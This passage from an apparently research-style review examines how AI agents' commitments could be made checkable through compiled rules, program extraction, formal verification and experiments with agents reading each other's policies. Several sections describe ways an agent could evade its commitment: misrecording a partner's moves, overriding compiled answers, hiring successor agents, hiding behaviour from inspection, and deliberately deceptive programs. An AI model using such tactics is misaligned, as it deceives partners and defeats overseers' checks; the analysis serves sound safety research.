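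Compiled networks waste space because every variable keeps its channels in all layers, even those that don't use it. Lindner and colleagues tried to reduce the waste by training a compression step. It shrank one program, which calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are "x", from 14 channels to 6 with almost no loss of accuracy. A compressed sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs differed from the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means that two outputs point in the same direction). The compressed network had apparently begun to store each symbol's destination as a single number instead of using a separate channel for each destination. The source program no longer described how the network worked, so a reader could not rely on it to predict the network's outputs on untested inputs.

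Further training can damage a compiled rule even without compression. Shaw and colleagues proved that if the training data never require a part of a program, some weights in the compiled network can change without affecting any prediction on those data. For example, if every partner in the training data cooperated, training could alter the row of the table that sets the response to a defection. A developer who trains the rest of an agent therefore has to freeze the compiled weights.

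The main limit on compiling rules into weights is what people can write down. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to program a strong language model in RASP, and they point out that no other programming language would do either. Nor can people be expected to program the judgments that many contracts depend on, such as whether a partner made a reasonable effort. A short rule about a partner's last move works only after something has classified that move as cooperation (C) or defection (D).

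### Turning a trained network back into a program

Training could help where nobody knows how to write the rule. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers under constraints that let software convert them into Python programs. Each attention head or feed-forward block reads only a few named variables and writes its result to its own channels. Attention heads follow explicit matching rules, and feed-forward blocks act as lookup tables.

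Ordinary training makes many small adjustments, but a choice such as which variable to read can't be changed in small steps. Friedman and colleagues therefore started the network with mixtures of the options and gradually sharpened them until each mixture was almost entirely one option. The software then fixes each choice and writes out the program.

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven small tasks, including sorting, reversing a sequence and matching brackets, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 symbols. The programs exceeded 99 percent accuracy on five tasks but reached only 75.69 percent on ranking symbols by how often they occur. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks. Both kinds of network became less accurate with longer inputs and more distinct symbols, but the programs' accuracy fell faster, and the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. At finding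 names in news articles, a program did slightly better than a small ordinary transformer, scoring 76.1 out of 100 against 70.5. Friedman and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to training, because people can write a perfect program of the required kind for many of the tasks.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, retested the method and counted an answer as right only if every symbol in it was right. These are some of the results for the best programs from their first round of training:

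| Task | Correct symbols | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Adding numbers of one or two digits | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Even the program with a perfect score for counting made mistakes. Given seven copies of the symbol 4, it counted seven and then answered six. Reading the code revealed that seven was missing from its list of possible answers, because no training example had that answer. Lee and colleagues then ran a similar program on all 335,922 inputs it was supposed to handle and found 42 wrong answers, or about 1 in 8,000. After they added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks answered every input correctly. The errors had occurred on inputs where one symbol kept repeating. If the program were a commitment,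 such an input could be the record of a partner who has always cooperated.

Converting a network into a program can change what it does. During training on addition, one network that still used mixtures of choices got 90.50 percent of answers completely right, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.16 percent. A reader can rely on the program only if the committer runs the version with fixed choices.

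Readable code can also be too long to understand. Friedman and colleagues' sorting program has about 300 lines, and two of the frequency-ranking programs that Lee and colleagues studied have more than 2,000 each. Lee and colleagues could explain individual mistakes, such as a correct count that pushed the final answer in the wrong direction, but they did not work out how either program worked as a whole. A handwritten program has the advantage that its author began with a rule a person could state.

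### Compiled parts inside trained language models

Lindner et al. and Shaw et al. both suggested putting compiled parts into trained networks, and researchers have since done so. Tracr and ALTA leave out normalization, which in language models rescales each number by a factor the compiler can't know in advance.

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) stores a reference value of 1 beside each number so that the number can be recovered after normalization rescales it. If normalization turns the reference into 0.02 and a stored 7 into 0.14, dividing 0.14 by 0.02 still gives 7. Sah used this method to compile arithmetic on numbers of up to six digits, without any training, into two language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 with 3 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion. The circuits have their own channels and increase the number of nonzero weights in each model by at most 0.057 percent.

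On 1,200 problems, the modified Granite scored 99.17 percent and the modified Qwen 100 percent, compared with 42.2 and 61.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on 12,800 examples. The circuits never switched on by mistake in 11,134 tests with unrelated text, and the models kept their language ability on all 14 comparisons Sah specified in advance. Sah also compiled logical rules with three conditions, which gave the right answer in all 1,728 tests. An example of a three-condition rule is "Pay if the goods have arrived, the invoice matches and no dispute is open." Sah measured all of these figures.

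Granite's few errors disappeared when the circuit used more precise numbers. Language models often run in a 16-bit format that represents every whole number up to 256 exactly but cannot represent 257. A compiled rule that accepts offers of at least 257 could therefore also accept 256, so the reader has to know the number format as well as the weights.

A compiled part of a network can be exact without being readable. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) trained a small network to write children's stories one character at a time, using only whole-number arithmetic. They then compiled it into 40 extra layers in front of the 24 layers of a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights. In their tests, the compiled version produced exactly the same characters as the original network. But the original network's 5.7 million nonzero weights came from training, and copying them exactly does not explain them.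 The combined model takes up 18.1 GB, compared with about 1.6 GB for the Qwen model alone at two bytes per weight.

*Program-as-Weights* (2026) produces weights that are even harder to read as a rule. Its compiler is itself a trained language model, which turns a written description of a task into about 38.5 million weights that adapt another model. A person can read the description but has no proof that the weights carry it out.

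A developer could instead write the rule as ordinary source code, which is easier to read than weights. The main reason to compile the rule into weights is to put it in the same file as the agent, so that a reader can inspect how the two connect.

### The network around the rule

A compiled commitment is weakest where the rule connects to the trained network around it. A reader can be certain of what the rule computes, but the trained network may determine when the rule runs, what information it receives and how its output is used.

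LM² shows the first difficulty. The program around the model prompts it to classify whether a message requests a story, and calls the story writer only if the model gives "yes" a higher score than "no". If an agent's compiled promise were triggered in the same way, the trained part of the agent would decide whether the promise applied. An agent that had learned to answer "no" when cheating brought a high reward would break its promise without running the rule.

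An agent could also feed the rule false inputs, as it could with a trained decision module, and training the agent for profit would favour this. In the tit-for-tat example, some part of the agent has to read the partner's messages and record each move as C or D. Suppose the partner has cooperated and the agent records a D. The compiled rule correctly defects, and the agent earns 5 instead of 3. If this happened once in 20 rounds, the partner could not easily tell whether the misreading was accidental or deliberate.

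The language model can also override a compiled answer. Sah's circuits return control to the language model as soon as they finish a calculation. This is convenient for arithmetic, but an agent built this way could output the compiled "cooperate" and then cancel the payment in its next sentence.

In their survey of readable architectures, Gao and colleagues count a design as interpretable by construction only if its readable parts lie on the critical path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. A rule that the agent ignores fails this test, but a rule that receives false records passes, because changing it would still change the agent's move.

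LM² contains two mechanisms that could protect the rule's answer. While the story writer is producing a character, a signal stops the original layers from adding anything to the output. The story characters are also separate vocabulary entries, and when the model is writing ordinary text, the added layers lower these entries' scores by about a million, which effectively rules them out. A developer could reserve two such entries for "cooperate" and "defect" and make the agent's payment system respond only to them. The trained layers could then no longer choose the committed action, but they could still record the partner's move falsely. As with a trained module, preventing this requires the circuit to read the facts directly from an outside source.

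Even with honest records and a protected answer, an agent can find ways to cheat. The 2020 post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* makes this point about simple automatic devices, such as the Soviet system that could order nuclear retaliation from sensor readings alone. These devices are appealing because they separate a commitment from the agent's complicated reasoning, so outsiders can see how the commitment works. But according to the post, the intelligent agent can still arrange its surroundings so that it gets to defect. For example, an agent with a compiled rule to pay when goods reach its warehouse could close the warehouse to avoid paying.

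Such devices are too crude for complicated contracts, and they respond badly to events that nobody planned for. The post notes that nuclear warning systems have come close to causing launches because of unusual weather. To choose a good trigger, the designer needs an accurate picture of the environment and the other players' behavior. A compiled rule has the same problem, as the missing first move and the misrecorded D showed even in a three-line rule.

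Another option in the post is to negotiate through a separate agent that exists only for that negotiation and is trained where others can watch. A small compiled network would be an extreme version of this agent, since it could contain only the promise. According to the post, a single deal probably can't be separated so cleanly from carrying it out, because enforcing the terms would probably take a more generally capable agent.

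## Proofs about networks trained to be verifiable

Someone who compiles a rule into weights knows exactly what those weights compute, but most of an agent's policy will come from training. A formal proof can provide similar certainty about trained weights. The person seeking the proof specifies a set of inputs (the pre-condition) and a property of the output (the post-condition). The proof establishes that the output has that property for every input in the set, including inputs nobody has run.

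For an agent that has promised to pay for goods, the pre-condition might be that the delivery record reads "arrived" and the invoice is between $1 and $10,000. The post-condition would be that "pay" scores higher than "refuse". An explanation that correctly predicted the agent's choice on a thousand sample invoices would not guarantee its choice at other amounts, while a proof would cover every amount from $1 to $10,000. The proof would not cover an invoice for $10,001, and it would not detect whether another part of the agent had falsified the delivery record.

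### How a program proves something about a network

The simplest method of proof sends ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which the input *x* lies between 0 and 1, one neuron computes *x* + 2, another computes 2 − *x*, and the output is their sum. The first neuron's value lies between 2 and 3 and the second's between 1 and 2, so the output must lie between 3 and 5. If an agent cooperates whenever the output exceeds 3.5, these ranges can't prove that it will. But the output is always 4, because the two *x* terms cancel. A method that tracks *x* through both neurons can prove this, so a failed proof may only mean that the method was too coarse.

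Both neurons in the example are positive for every permitted input, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. A neuron that computes *x* − 0.5 is harder to handle, because its ReLU is off when *x* is below 0.5 and on when it is above. Xiao and colleagues call such a neuron unstable. An exact verifier, which always reaches the right answer given enough time, may have to consider both cases. With 100 unstable neurons there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Verifiers can often dismiss many combinations at once, but in the worst case the work can grow exponentially.

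### Training networks that are cheaper to verify

Xiao and colleagues changed the training so that the verifier would have less to do. Their networks recognized handwritten digits, and the property to prove was that no change of up to 0.1 in the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could make the network misread a given picture. They started with adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the network, and added further measures one at a time:

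| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Pictures with a proof | Average time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 seconds |
| + penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 seconds |
| + setting tiny weights to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 seconds |
| + removing ReLUs that rarely switch | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 seconds |
| + penalty on unstable neurons | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 seconds |

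The verifier's time limit was an hour per picture in the first row, which covers only 100 pictures, and two minutes in the others. Most of the gain came from weight sparsity, which also made the circuits in OpenAI's small transformers easier to trace.

The last measure encourages each neuron's input range to stay on one side of zero. If *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest values that can enter a ReLU, training adds a penalty of −tanh(1 + *u* × *l*). When both have the same sign, the neuron is stable and the penalty is low. For example, the penalty is about −1 when *l* = 1 and *u* = 3, but about 0.96 when *l* = −1 and *u* = 3. A stronger penalty left one network with 16 percent as many unstable neurons, made it 65 times faster to verify, and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point.

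On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the loss of accuracy was much larger. For the hardest property tested, the penalty raised the share of photographs with a proof from 7.09 to 20.27 percent but lowered ordinary accuracy from 50.69 to 40.45 percent. Larger size also made verification harder. In the hardest digit test, a larger network was slightly more accurate than the smaller one and withstood attacks better, but the verifier proved the property for only 59.60 percent of pictures, compared with 80.68 percent for the smaller one. The larger network was probably no less reliable, but a reader who needed a proof would have preferred the smaller one.

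These results cover small changes to one picture at a time. Someone reading a network's commitments needs a proof about a whole class of situations, and has to describe that class in terms of the network's inputs. This is hard for a condition such as good faith.

### Replacing the network with a policy that is easy to check

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, instead trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether the ball in the video game Pong is to the left of the paddle. Their algorithm, VIPER, runs the current tree, records what the network would have done in each situation, and trains a new tree on all the records so far. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong move would do more harm, which keeps the trees small. VIPER needed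 769 nodes to play Pong perfectly, while an older method without this weighting needed 7,967.

They then built a simpler version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the player must keep it from hitting the floor. The network and a tree with 31 nodes both played perfectly in 50 test games, but a player who loses nearly 6 percent of games would still win 50 in a row about one time in twenty. When they used a verifier to check whether the tree could ever lose, it found a counterexample. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

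Adding one node to the tree fixed the fault, and the verifier then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the box always returns there within 40 steps, so the same argument can be repeated for a game of any length. This kind of argument could also support a promise to keep cooperating for as long as a relationship lasts.

The fault was in the tree, not in the network it had learned from, although Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had other faults. A proof about a tree applies only to the tree, so the committer has to let the tree make the decisions, which can reduce performance. In a simulated running task, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 and the network scored 4,189, a difference of about 4 percent.

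Proving that the player never loses also required exact rules for how the ball moves. Bastani and colleagues lacked those rules for the original Pong, so they could prove only that small errors in the tree's input wouldn't change its move. A committer who promises a result in the outside world, rather than a response to an input, faces the same difficulty.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verification programs in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ranked tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen. α,β-CROWN won both times. It computes upper and lower limits as linear functions of the input rather than as plain ranges, so terms can cancel as in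 the example above. When the limits are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and tightens the limits for each. Its underlying library handles several kinds of network, including transformers.

This is far from verifying a language model. The organizers allow at most six hours for a set of related problems, and both reports describe neural network verification as an open problem. One team in the 2025 competition added a method that works better on larger networks, but it gives only probabilistic guarantees. If such a guarantee concerns inputs drawn at random from some source, a partner who can choose the inputs could look for ones that violate the property.

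Verification programs can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. A reader who depends on a proof could run two independent programs, and should give more weight to a program whose method is mathematically guaranteed to account for rounding errors.

In 2026 the competition changed its format for writing down properties, which makes it more relevant to commitments between agents. The old format could not express a claim about several runs of a network. The new one has a formal grammar and allows a single property to refer to more than one network. It can express "if your network cooperates in this situation, mine does too", although the organizers did not design it for such promises.

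Other researchers verify networks together with the system they control. *Hyperlyve* (2026) presents a method for proving that a system, such as a machine steered by a neural network, always settles at its target. The method trains a second network to compute a quantity that should fall as the system moves, then checks every region in which the ReLUs keep the same on/off pattern. If it finds a violation, training resumes with that case included. The method lists these regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools, but the paper proves that the general problem is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

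Training for verifiability has also moved beyond stable neurons. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls the approach "verifiability by design" and describes networks made entirely of logic gates, such as AND and OR. A 2025 study found that programs that solve logical formulas can verify these networks more efficiently. The networks are closer to the compiled rules described earlier than to a language model, but their rules are learned in training.

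### Turning an explanation into a proof

Most verification tools use a network's architecture and weights without any explanation of what the weights do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

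The networks worked by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attended to. Each step up in size multiplied the attention by about 3.4, so a 50 received about 3.4 times as much as a 49. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. The proofs establish a minimum accuracy over all inputs, and the length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. Here are some of the averages:

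| What the proof relies on | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Splitting the network into its three paths | 34 million | 95.31% |
| The full explanation, with refinements | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first. It uses the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from the same numbers. The refinement missing from the last row relies on some parts of the network barely changing from one input to another. Without it, the proof takes about as much computation but guarantees only half the accuracy.

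The guarantees weaken because the shorter proofs replace parts of the network with approximations and assume the worst case for everything left out. Ablation tests set the unexplained parts to zero or to their average, whereas Gross and colleagues set them to whatever values would hurt performance most. One family of proofs treated the network's attention as depending on a single quantity, and its guarantee was stronger for networks that came closer to fitting that description. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to grade explanations, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a simpler explanation gives a shorter proof.

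These proofs suit a reader who doesn't trust the committer. Each proof combines a general argument, which holds for any weights, with a calculation on the weights at hand. If the committer supplies a false explanation, the calculation returns a guarantee that is weak but still true.

The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. In a deep network, if each of 12 layers could at worst double an error, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 41. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour, but a reader who suspects cheating can't assume that the errors are typical.

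A guarantee of average accuracy also cannot rule out cheating on a commitment. An accuracy of at least 95.31 percent still allows wrong answers on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and those might include every input on which the agent would gain by cheating. The reader would need a separate guarantee for those inputs. The networks were also tiny, with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward blocks, and nobody had trained them to be easy to verify. Sparse weights ought to leave fewer unexplained terms, but Gross and colleagues did not test that.

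### When a simplified model misleads

Many explanations replace part of a network with something simpler and assume that the replacement will keep behaving like the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this assumption on inputs unlike the training data in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested at most 10 deep, and then simplified the information that the second layer's attention uses to find the matching bracket.

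The simplified model kept only four of the 32 dimensions, yet made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On arrangements absent from the training data, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A different simplification, which directed all attention to a single bracket, matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

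The first simplification could therefore lead a reader to think a reliable agent is unreliable in a new situation, and the second could lead them to overestimate an agent's reliability. In both cases, agreement on familiar data did not reveal the error.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested larger models, trained to complete Java code, on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was widest where the model had to copy a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head left 75 percent of these predictions unchanged in Java and as few as 61 percent in an unfamiliar language. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. The models were still small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They note that fitting the simplification to more varied data might help.

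Commitments matter most in unfamiliar situations, such as a first chance to cheat for a very large sum, and a simplified model is least reliable there. A reader can address this by proving a limit on how much the simplified model and the original can differ on any input that meets the pre-condition. Otherwise the committer has to run the simplified model in place of the original, as with Bastani and colleagues' trees.

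### A committer who may be dishonest

Theoretical results show that a trainer can sometimes hide behaviour in a network so that inspection does not find it. Finding nothing suspicious is therefore weaker evidence when the committer had a reason to cheat.

A proof about every input in a set holds regardless of who trained the network or why. Hidden behaviour could remain only where the proof doesn't apply, such as on inputs outside the pre-condition, on the share of inputs that an average guarantee doesn't cover, or in parts of the agent beyond the network. The reader should therefore choose the pre-condition, because a committer could choose one that covers only harmless cases. The resulting proof would be true but selective, much like the promises that Artemov and Prud'homme studied.

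A dishonest committer could also offer a network that no verifier can check before running out of time. Programs that cooperate only when they have a proof would defect against it. But a reader who refused to cooperate with any unverified network today would turn away nearly every capable agent, honest or not.

Requiring a particular architecture would help the reader. For example, the reader might accept only decision trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes, or small networks with few unstable neurons in the situations that matter. The reader can check these requirements on the finished weights, without knowing how training went. An honest committer gives up some performance to meet them, but a dishonest one can no longer claim that its network is too complicated to verify. The requirement makes a proof feasible, but it doesn't make the policy trustworthy. The 31-node tree would have met any sensible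 size limit while it still had its fault.

The requirement also has to limit side channels, such as the unnamed concepts in Steerling-8B. If the readable part always scores "pay" at least 0.5 above "refuse", and a side channel can change each score by at most 0.2, then the channel can narrow the gap by at most 0.4, so the agent will pay regardless of what the channel contains.

An observer of the training run could see which data the developer used and what behaviour training rewarded. They could also check claims that can't be checked from the finished weights alone, such as whether gradient routing sent the right examples to the right module. This makes deliberate deception harder, but it doesn't establish what the network learned, because training can produce cheating that the developer never intended, as it did in the agent that sought out ghosts where nobody was checking.

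The observer must also check that the file the committer delivers came from the observed run. Repeating the run and comparing the weights would take a lot of compute for a large model, and might not give identical weights, because rounding can depend on the hardware and the order of operations. Taking the file directly from the run as it ends would be simpler. Observing a run is most useful for large networks, where a proof is infeasible and the reader has to judge how likely deception is. For a small decision network, the reader learns more from a proof about the finished weights.

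### Whether the inspected network is the one that acts

A proof applies to one particular set of weights, so the last item on the checklist, that the network shown is the one that will run, needs separate evidence.

The easy part is tying a promise to a particular network. A cryptographic hash is a short number that anyone can compute from a file. Changing a single weight gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the committer publishes the hash along with its promise, it can't later claim that it meant a different network.

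The hash doesn't show which file the committer's computer has loaded. An auditor could check the machine, a neutral company could run the network on the committer's behalf, or a special chip could sign a record of what it loaded. The reader would then have to trust the auditor, the company or the chip's maker. Rerunning the published weights on the inputs from a deal would expose a substitution only after the harm was done, and only if the input records were accurate.

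Even the right file can behave slightly differently on different machines. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In earlier competitions, one tool could therefore prove a property while another produced a counterexample, and the organizers could in principle accept both. In 2026 they fixed the software version used to check counterexamples, and stopped treating counterexamples that depended on tiny output differences as proof that another tool was wrong. They acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how the software computes the network.

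A reader can allow for rounding error by requiring a margin. If rounding could change each score by up to 0.0001, the proof should show that "pay" scores more than 0.0002 higher than "refuse". It should also cover the number format the agent actually uses. The proof doesn't cover the agent's instructions, memory or payment software, which can change while the weights and their hash stay the same.

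If the agent keeps learning, each update changes its weights, and the old proof no longer applies. Repeating the proof after every update is feasible if it takes five seconds, but probably not if it takes a week. This is another reason to keep the decision network small and frozen while the rest of the agent learns.

### Successors and prepared surroundings

Even if the reader has a valid proof and knows that the right network is running, the agent could get around its promise by building or hiring a second agent that has promised nothing. For example, an agent that had committed never to undercut a partner's prices could set up another seller to do it. The proof would still hold, because the first agent's network never chose a lower price.

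The committer could promise not to create such agents, and a verifier could check this if the network chose from a short list of actions, none of which launched a program, hired anyone or transferred money to an unknown party. An agent that writes code or sends free-form messages does not choose from such a list. A message asking someone else to build a seller might look like any other message, and proving that no message could lead to one being built would require a model of how every recipient would respond. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their player would win the original Pong because they lacked a model of the game, which is far simpler than human behavior.

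The agent can also act before the inspection, for example by closing the warehouse whose deliveries trigger its promise to pay. The reader would then prove how the agent responds to deliveries it has already prevented.

Reading the network more closely wouldn't reveal this, because the weights contain no information about the closed warehouse. The reader would have to either inspect the network's surroundings too or define the promise by its result, such as payment by a fixed date. In the second case, a third party would hold a deposit that the committer loses if it doesn't pay. A deposit covers both successors and closed warehouses, because the reader doesn't need to know how the promise failed. It works only if the deposit is worth more than the gain from cheating and someone can tell whether the payment arrived.

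## Experiments in which agents read each other's policies

Program equilibrium theory shows that agents able to read each other's policies have stable ways to cooperate. It doesn't show that agents would learn to cooperate in these ways, or that real agents could read each other's policies. Researchers have tested this by giving artificial agents a simulation of the other agent's move, a single number for how much the two policies differ, or the other agent's source code. In two other experiments, the agents kept their policies private and exchanged binding proposals or checkable claims.

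None of these six experiments had agents read a neural network trained to be readable, so they don't test whether readability leads to trust. They do show how agents use access to each other's policies.

### Learners that can simulate each other

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, had two learning agents play the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and adjust their policies after each game. Mutual cooperation paid 30 each, mutual defection 10 each, and a lone defector got 40 while its victim got 0. An agent could simulate how its opponent would play against it before choosing its own move. Each policy consisted of four probabilities:

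- how often the agent simulates its opponent
- how often it cooperates when it doesn't simulate
- how often it cooperates after a simulated cooperation
- how often it cooperates after a simulated defection

Each agent had to skip the simulation at least once in 1,000 games on average, for the same reason that Oesterheld's program sometimes skips it. That program, which otherwise copies the simulated move, is one of the possible policies.

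Hutter ran each setting 100 times, with 1,000 learning steps per run. Ordinary learners, which adjust their policies as if the opponent's policy were fixed, ended up always defecting. When Hutter started them close to Oesterheld's program, they cooperated at first, but cooperation began to break down after a few hundred steps. Against an opponent that nearly always copies and occasionally acts at random, unconditional cooperation earns slightly more than copying, because a copied defection can lead to another. The learners therefore began to simulate less, which weakened each one's reason to cooperate with the other.

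Learners that anticipated each other's adjustments did much better. Hutter used two existing methods, LOLA and SOS, in which an agent predicts how its opponent's policy will change next and tries to steer that change. The agent has to assume how large the change will be. Two LOLA learners averaged 29.79 out of a possible 30 points when both assumed three times the true size, and 23.89 when both assumed thirty times the true size.

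All the agents in the one-shot game could simulate each other, so Hutter's comparison is between learning methods. This ability made cooperation possible, since agents without it have no reason to cooperate in such a game, but agents trained with ordinary learning did not learn to cooperate.

Access helped much less in Chicken, the game of the two drivers. With ordinary learners, one ended up always going straight and the other always swerving, for an average of 20 points. A learner that anticipated its opponent could gain by moving towards always going straight, since the opponent then had no better choice than to swerve. In one pairing of LOLA learners, the agent with the better setting averaged 33 points and its opponent 9.8. When both used the better setting, they averaged about 21, hardly more than ordinary learners. With simplified versions of LOLA and SOS that assumed very large adjustments,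 each agent predicted that the other would swerve, so both went straight, the worst outcome for each.

### Networks that see only a similarity score

Hutter's policies had only a few parameters. The agents in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* were neural networks, and each received one number that measured how much its policy differed from its opponent's. Oesterheld and colleagues designed a harder version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for them, in which a network had to learn one complicated function to cooperate and another to defect. Its output could also fall anywhere between the two. Full mutual cooperation gave each player −1, and full mutual defection gave each −5.

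The networks trained in turns, each learning its best response while the other stayed fixed. In 26 runs from random weights, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating with similar opponents and defecting against different ones helps a network only if its opponent already has such a policy, and randomly initialized networks don't.

Oesterheld and colleagues then added a preparatory stage in which each network trained alone to do well against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. In all 28 runs, this produced a network that cooperated when the difference was small and moved towards defection as it grew. After the networks trained further against each other, they reached a partly cooperative outcome in 26 of the 28 runs. The average payoff across all 28 runs was −2.77, about 56 percent of the way from full defection to full cooperation.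 The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, so neither was exploiting the other.

The networks cooperated almost fully after the preparatory stage and then partly unlearned this behavior. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that practice against random networks may not prepare an agent for an opponent that has learned to be uncooperative. Such an opponent may look much more like a cooperator than a random network does.

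Both groups received the number, so the comparison measures the effect of the preparatory stage. Theory covers the case without access, because mutual defection is the only stable outcome when the number never varies. The networks did not read each other's weights; instead, the researchers' software ran both networks on sampled inputs, averaged the distance between their outputs, and added some noise. Two policies that differed only on rare inputs would look almost identical by this measure.

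### Replacing weights with source code

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, give size as one reason why a neural network can't simply take another's weights as its input. Oesterheld and colleagues also named this obstacle. If two networks read each other, each has to grow to take in the other's weights, which gives the other more weights to read, and so on.

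The second reason is that weights are a poor description of what a network does. Reordering the units in a hidden layer rearranges the network's weights but leaves its behaviour unchanged, and a layer of 100 units has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders. Networks trained from different random starting points can also behave alike but have very different weights. Lin and colleagues say that there is currently no workable way for a network to learn to disregard such differences.

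They avoid the problem by writing policies as source code, which language models can already read. Their algorithm, Programmatic Iterated Best Response, uses OpenAI's o4-mini and works as follows:

1. Each of two agents starts with a simple program.
2. One program stays fixed. The language model reads its code and writes a program for the other agent that should do well against it.
3. Software runs the new program to check for crashes, then plays the two programs against each other several times.
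4. The error messages and game records become written feedback, which the algorithm uses to revise the language model's prompt. The model then tries again.
5. After a set number of attempts, the agents swap roles. At the end, the algorithm keeps the pair of programs with the highest combined payoff.

The language model reads the opponent's code only while writing its own program. The finished program does not take that code as input, so it can't respond if the opponent later submits something else. In Tennenholtz's program games, by contrast, a program that reads its opponent's code can punish the opponent for switching programs.

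Lin and colleagues tested the algorithm on three coordination games in which both players receive the same payoff. In the hardest one, the players get 11 each if both choose their first option but lose 30 each if one chooses the first and the other the second. The programs quickly reached the best possible outcome in all three. The fourth test was a grid world where two agents had to stand next to a piece of food and load it at the same time. Some games came close to the best known score, but the average was unstable and fell in the later stages. At some steps the code didn't run.

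The results suggest that a language model can use another agent's code to coordinate with it in simple games, but the main results include no count of independent runs and no comparison with agents that couldn't see the code. They also provide little evidence about trust, because no player in these games could gain by betraying the other. Lin and colleagues justify the direct exchange of policies by pointing to settings where nobody has a reason to deceive.

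### Cooperative and deceptive programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, by Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner, includes games in which agents can gain by cheating. Before running them, the researchers tested how well language models predict a program's conduct from its code. They used 239 existing programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with an average length of 76 lines. The models had to say whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers repeated the test with comments and class names removed, and again with every name in the code scrambled. These are some of the scores:

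| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models evidently judged the programs mainly by their logic, since removing the names lowered their accuracy only a little. This is encouraging, because a dishonest author could give a defecting program a friendly name. However, the researchers only removed the names and did not try misleading ones. The models also did worse on programs that make random choices. Even the best of them misjudged about one program in eight, although the test programs were not written to fool a reader. Newer models would probably score higher.

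In the games, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight language model. A run had ten stages, and in each stage each agent wrote a Python program that played ten rounds. An agent could see its opponent's previous program before writing, and each program could read the other's current code while it ran. The researchers did ten runs of each experiment. The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins and a player loses two points whenever its opponent takes a coin of the player's colour.

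The researchers told some agents to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped, including through the way their code looked. Another language model, GPT-4o, then classified what each program was doing.

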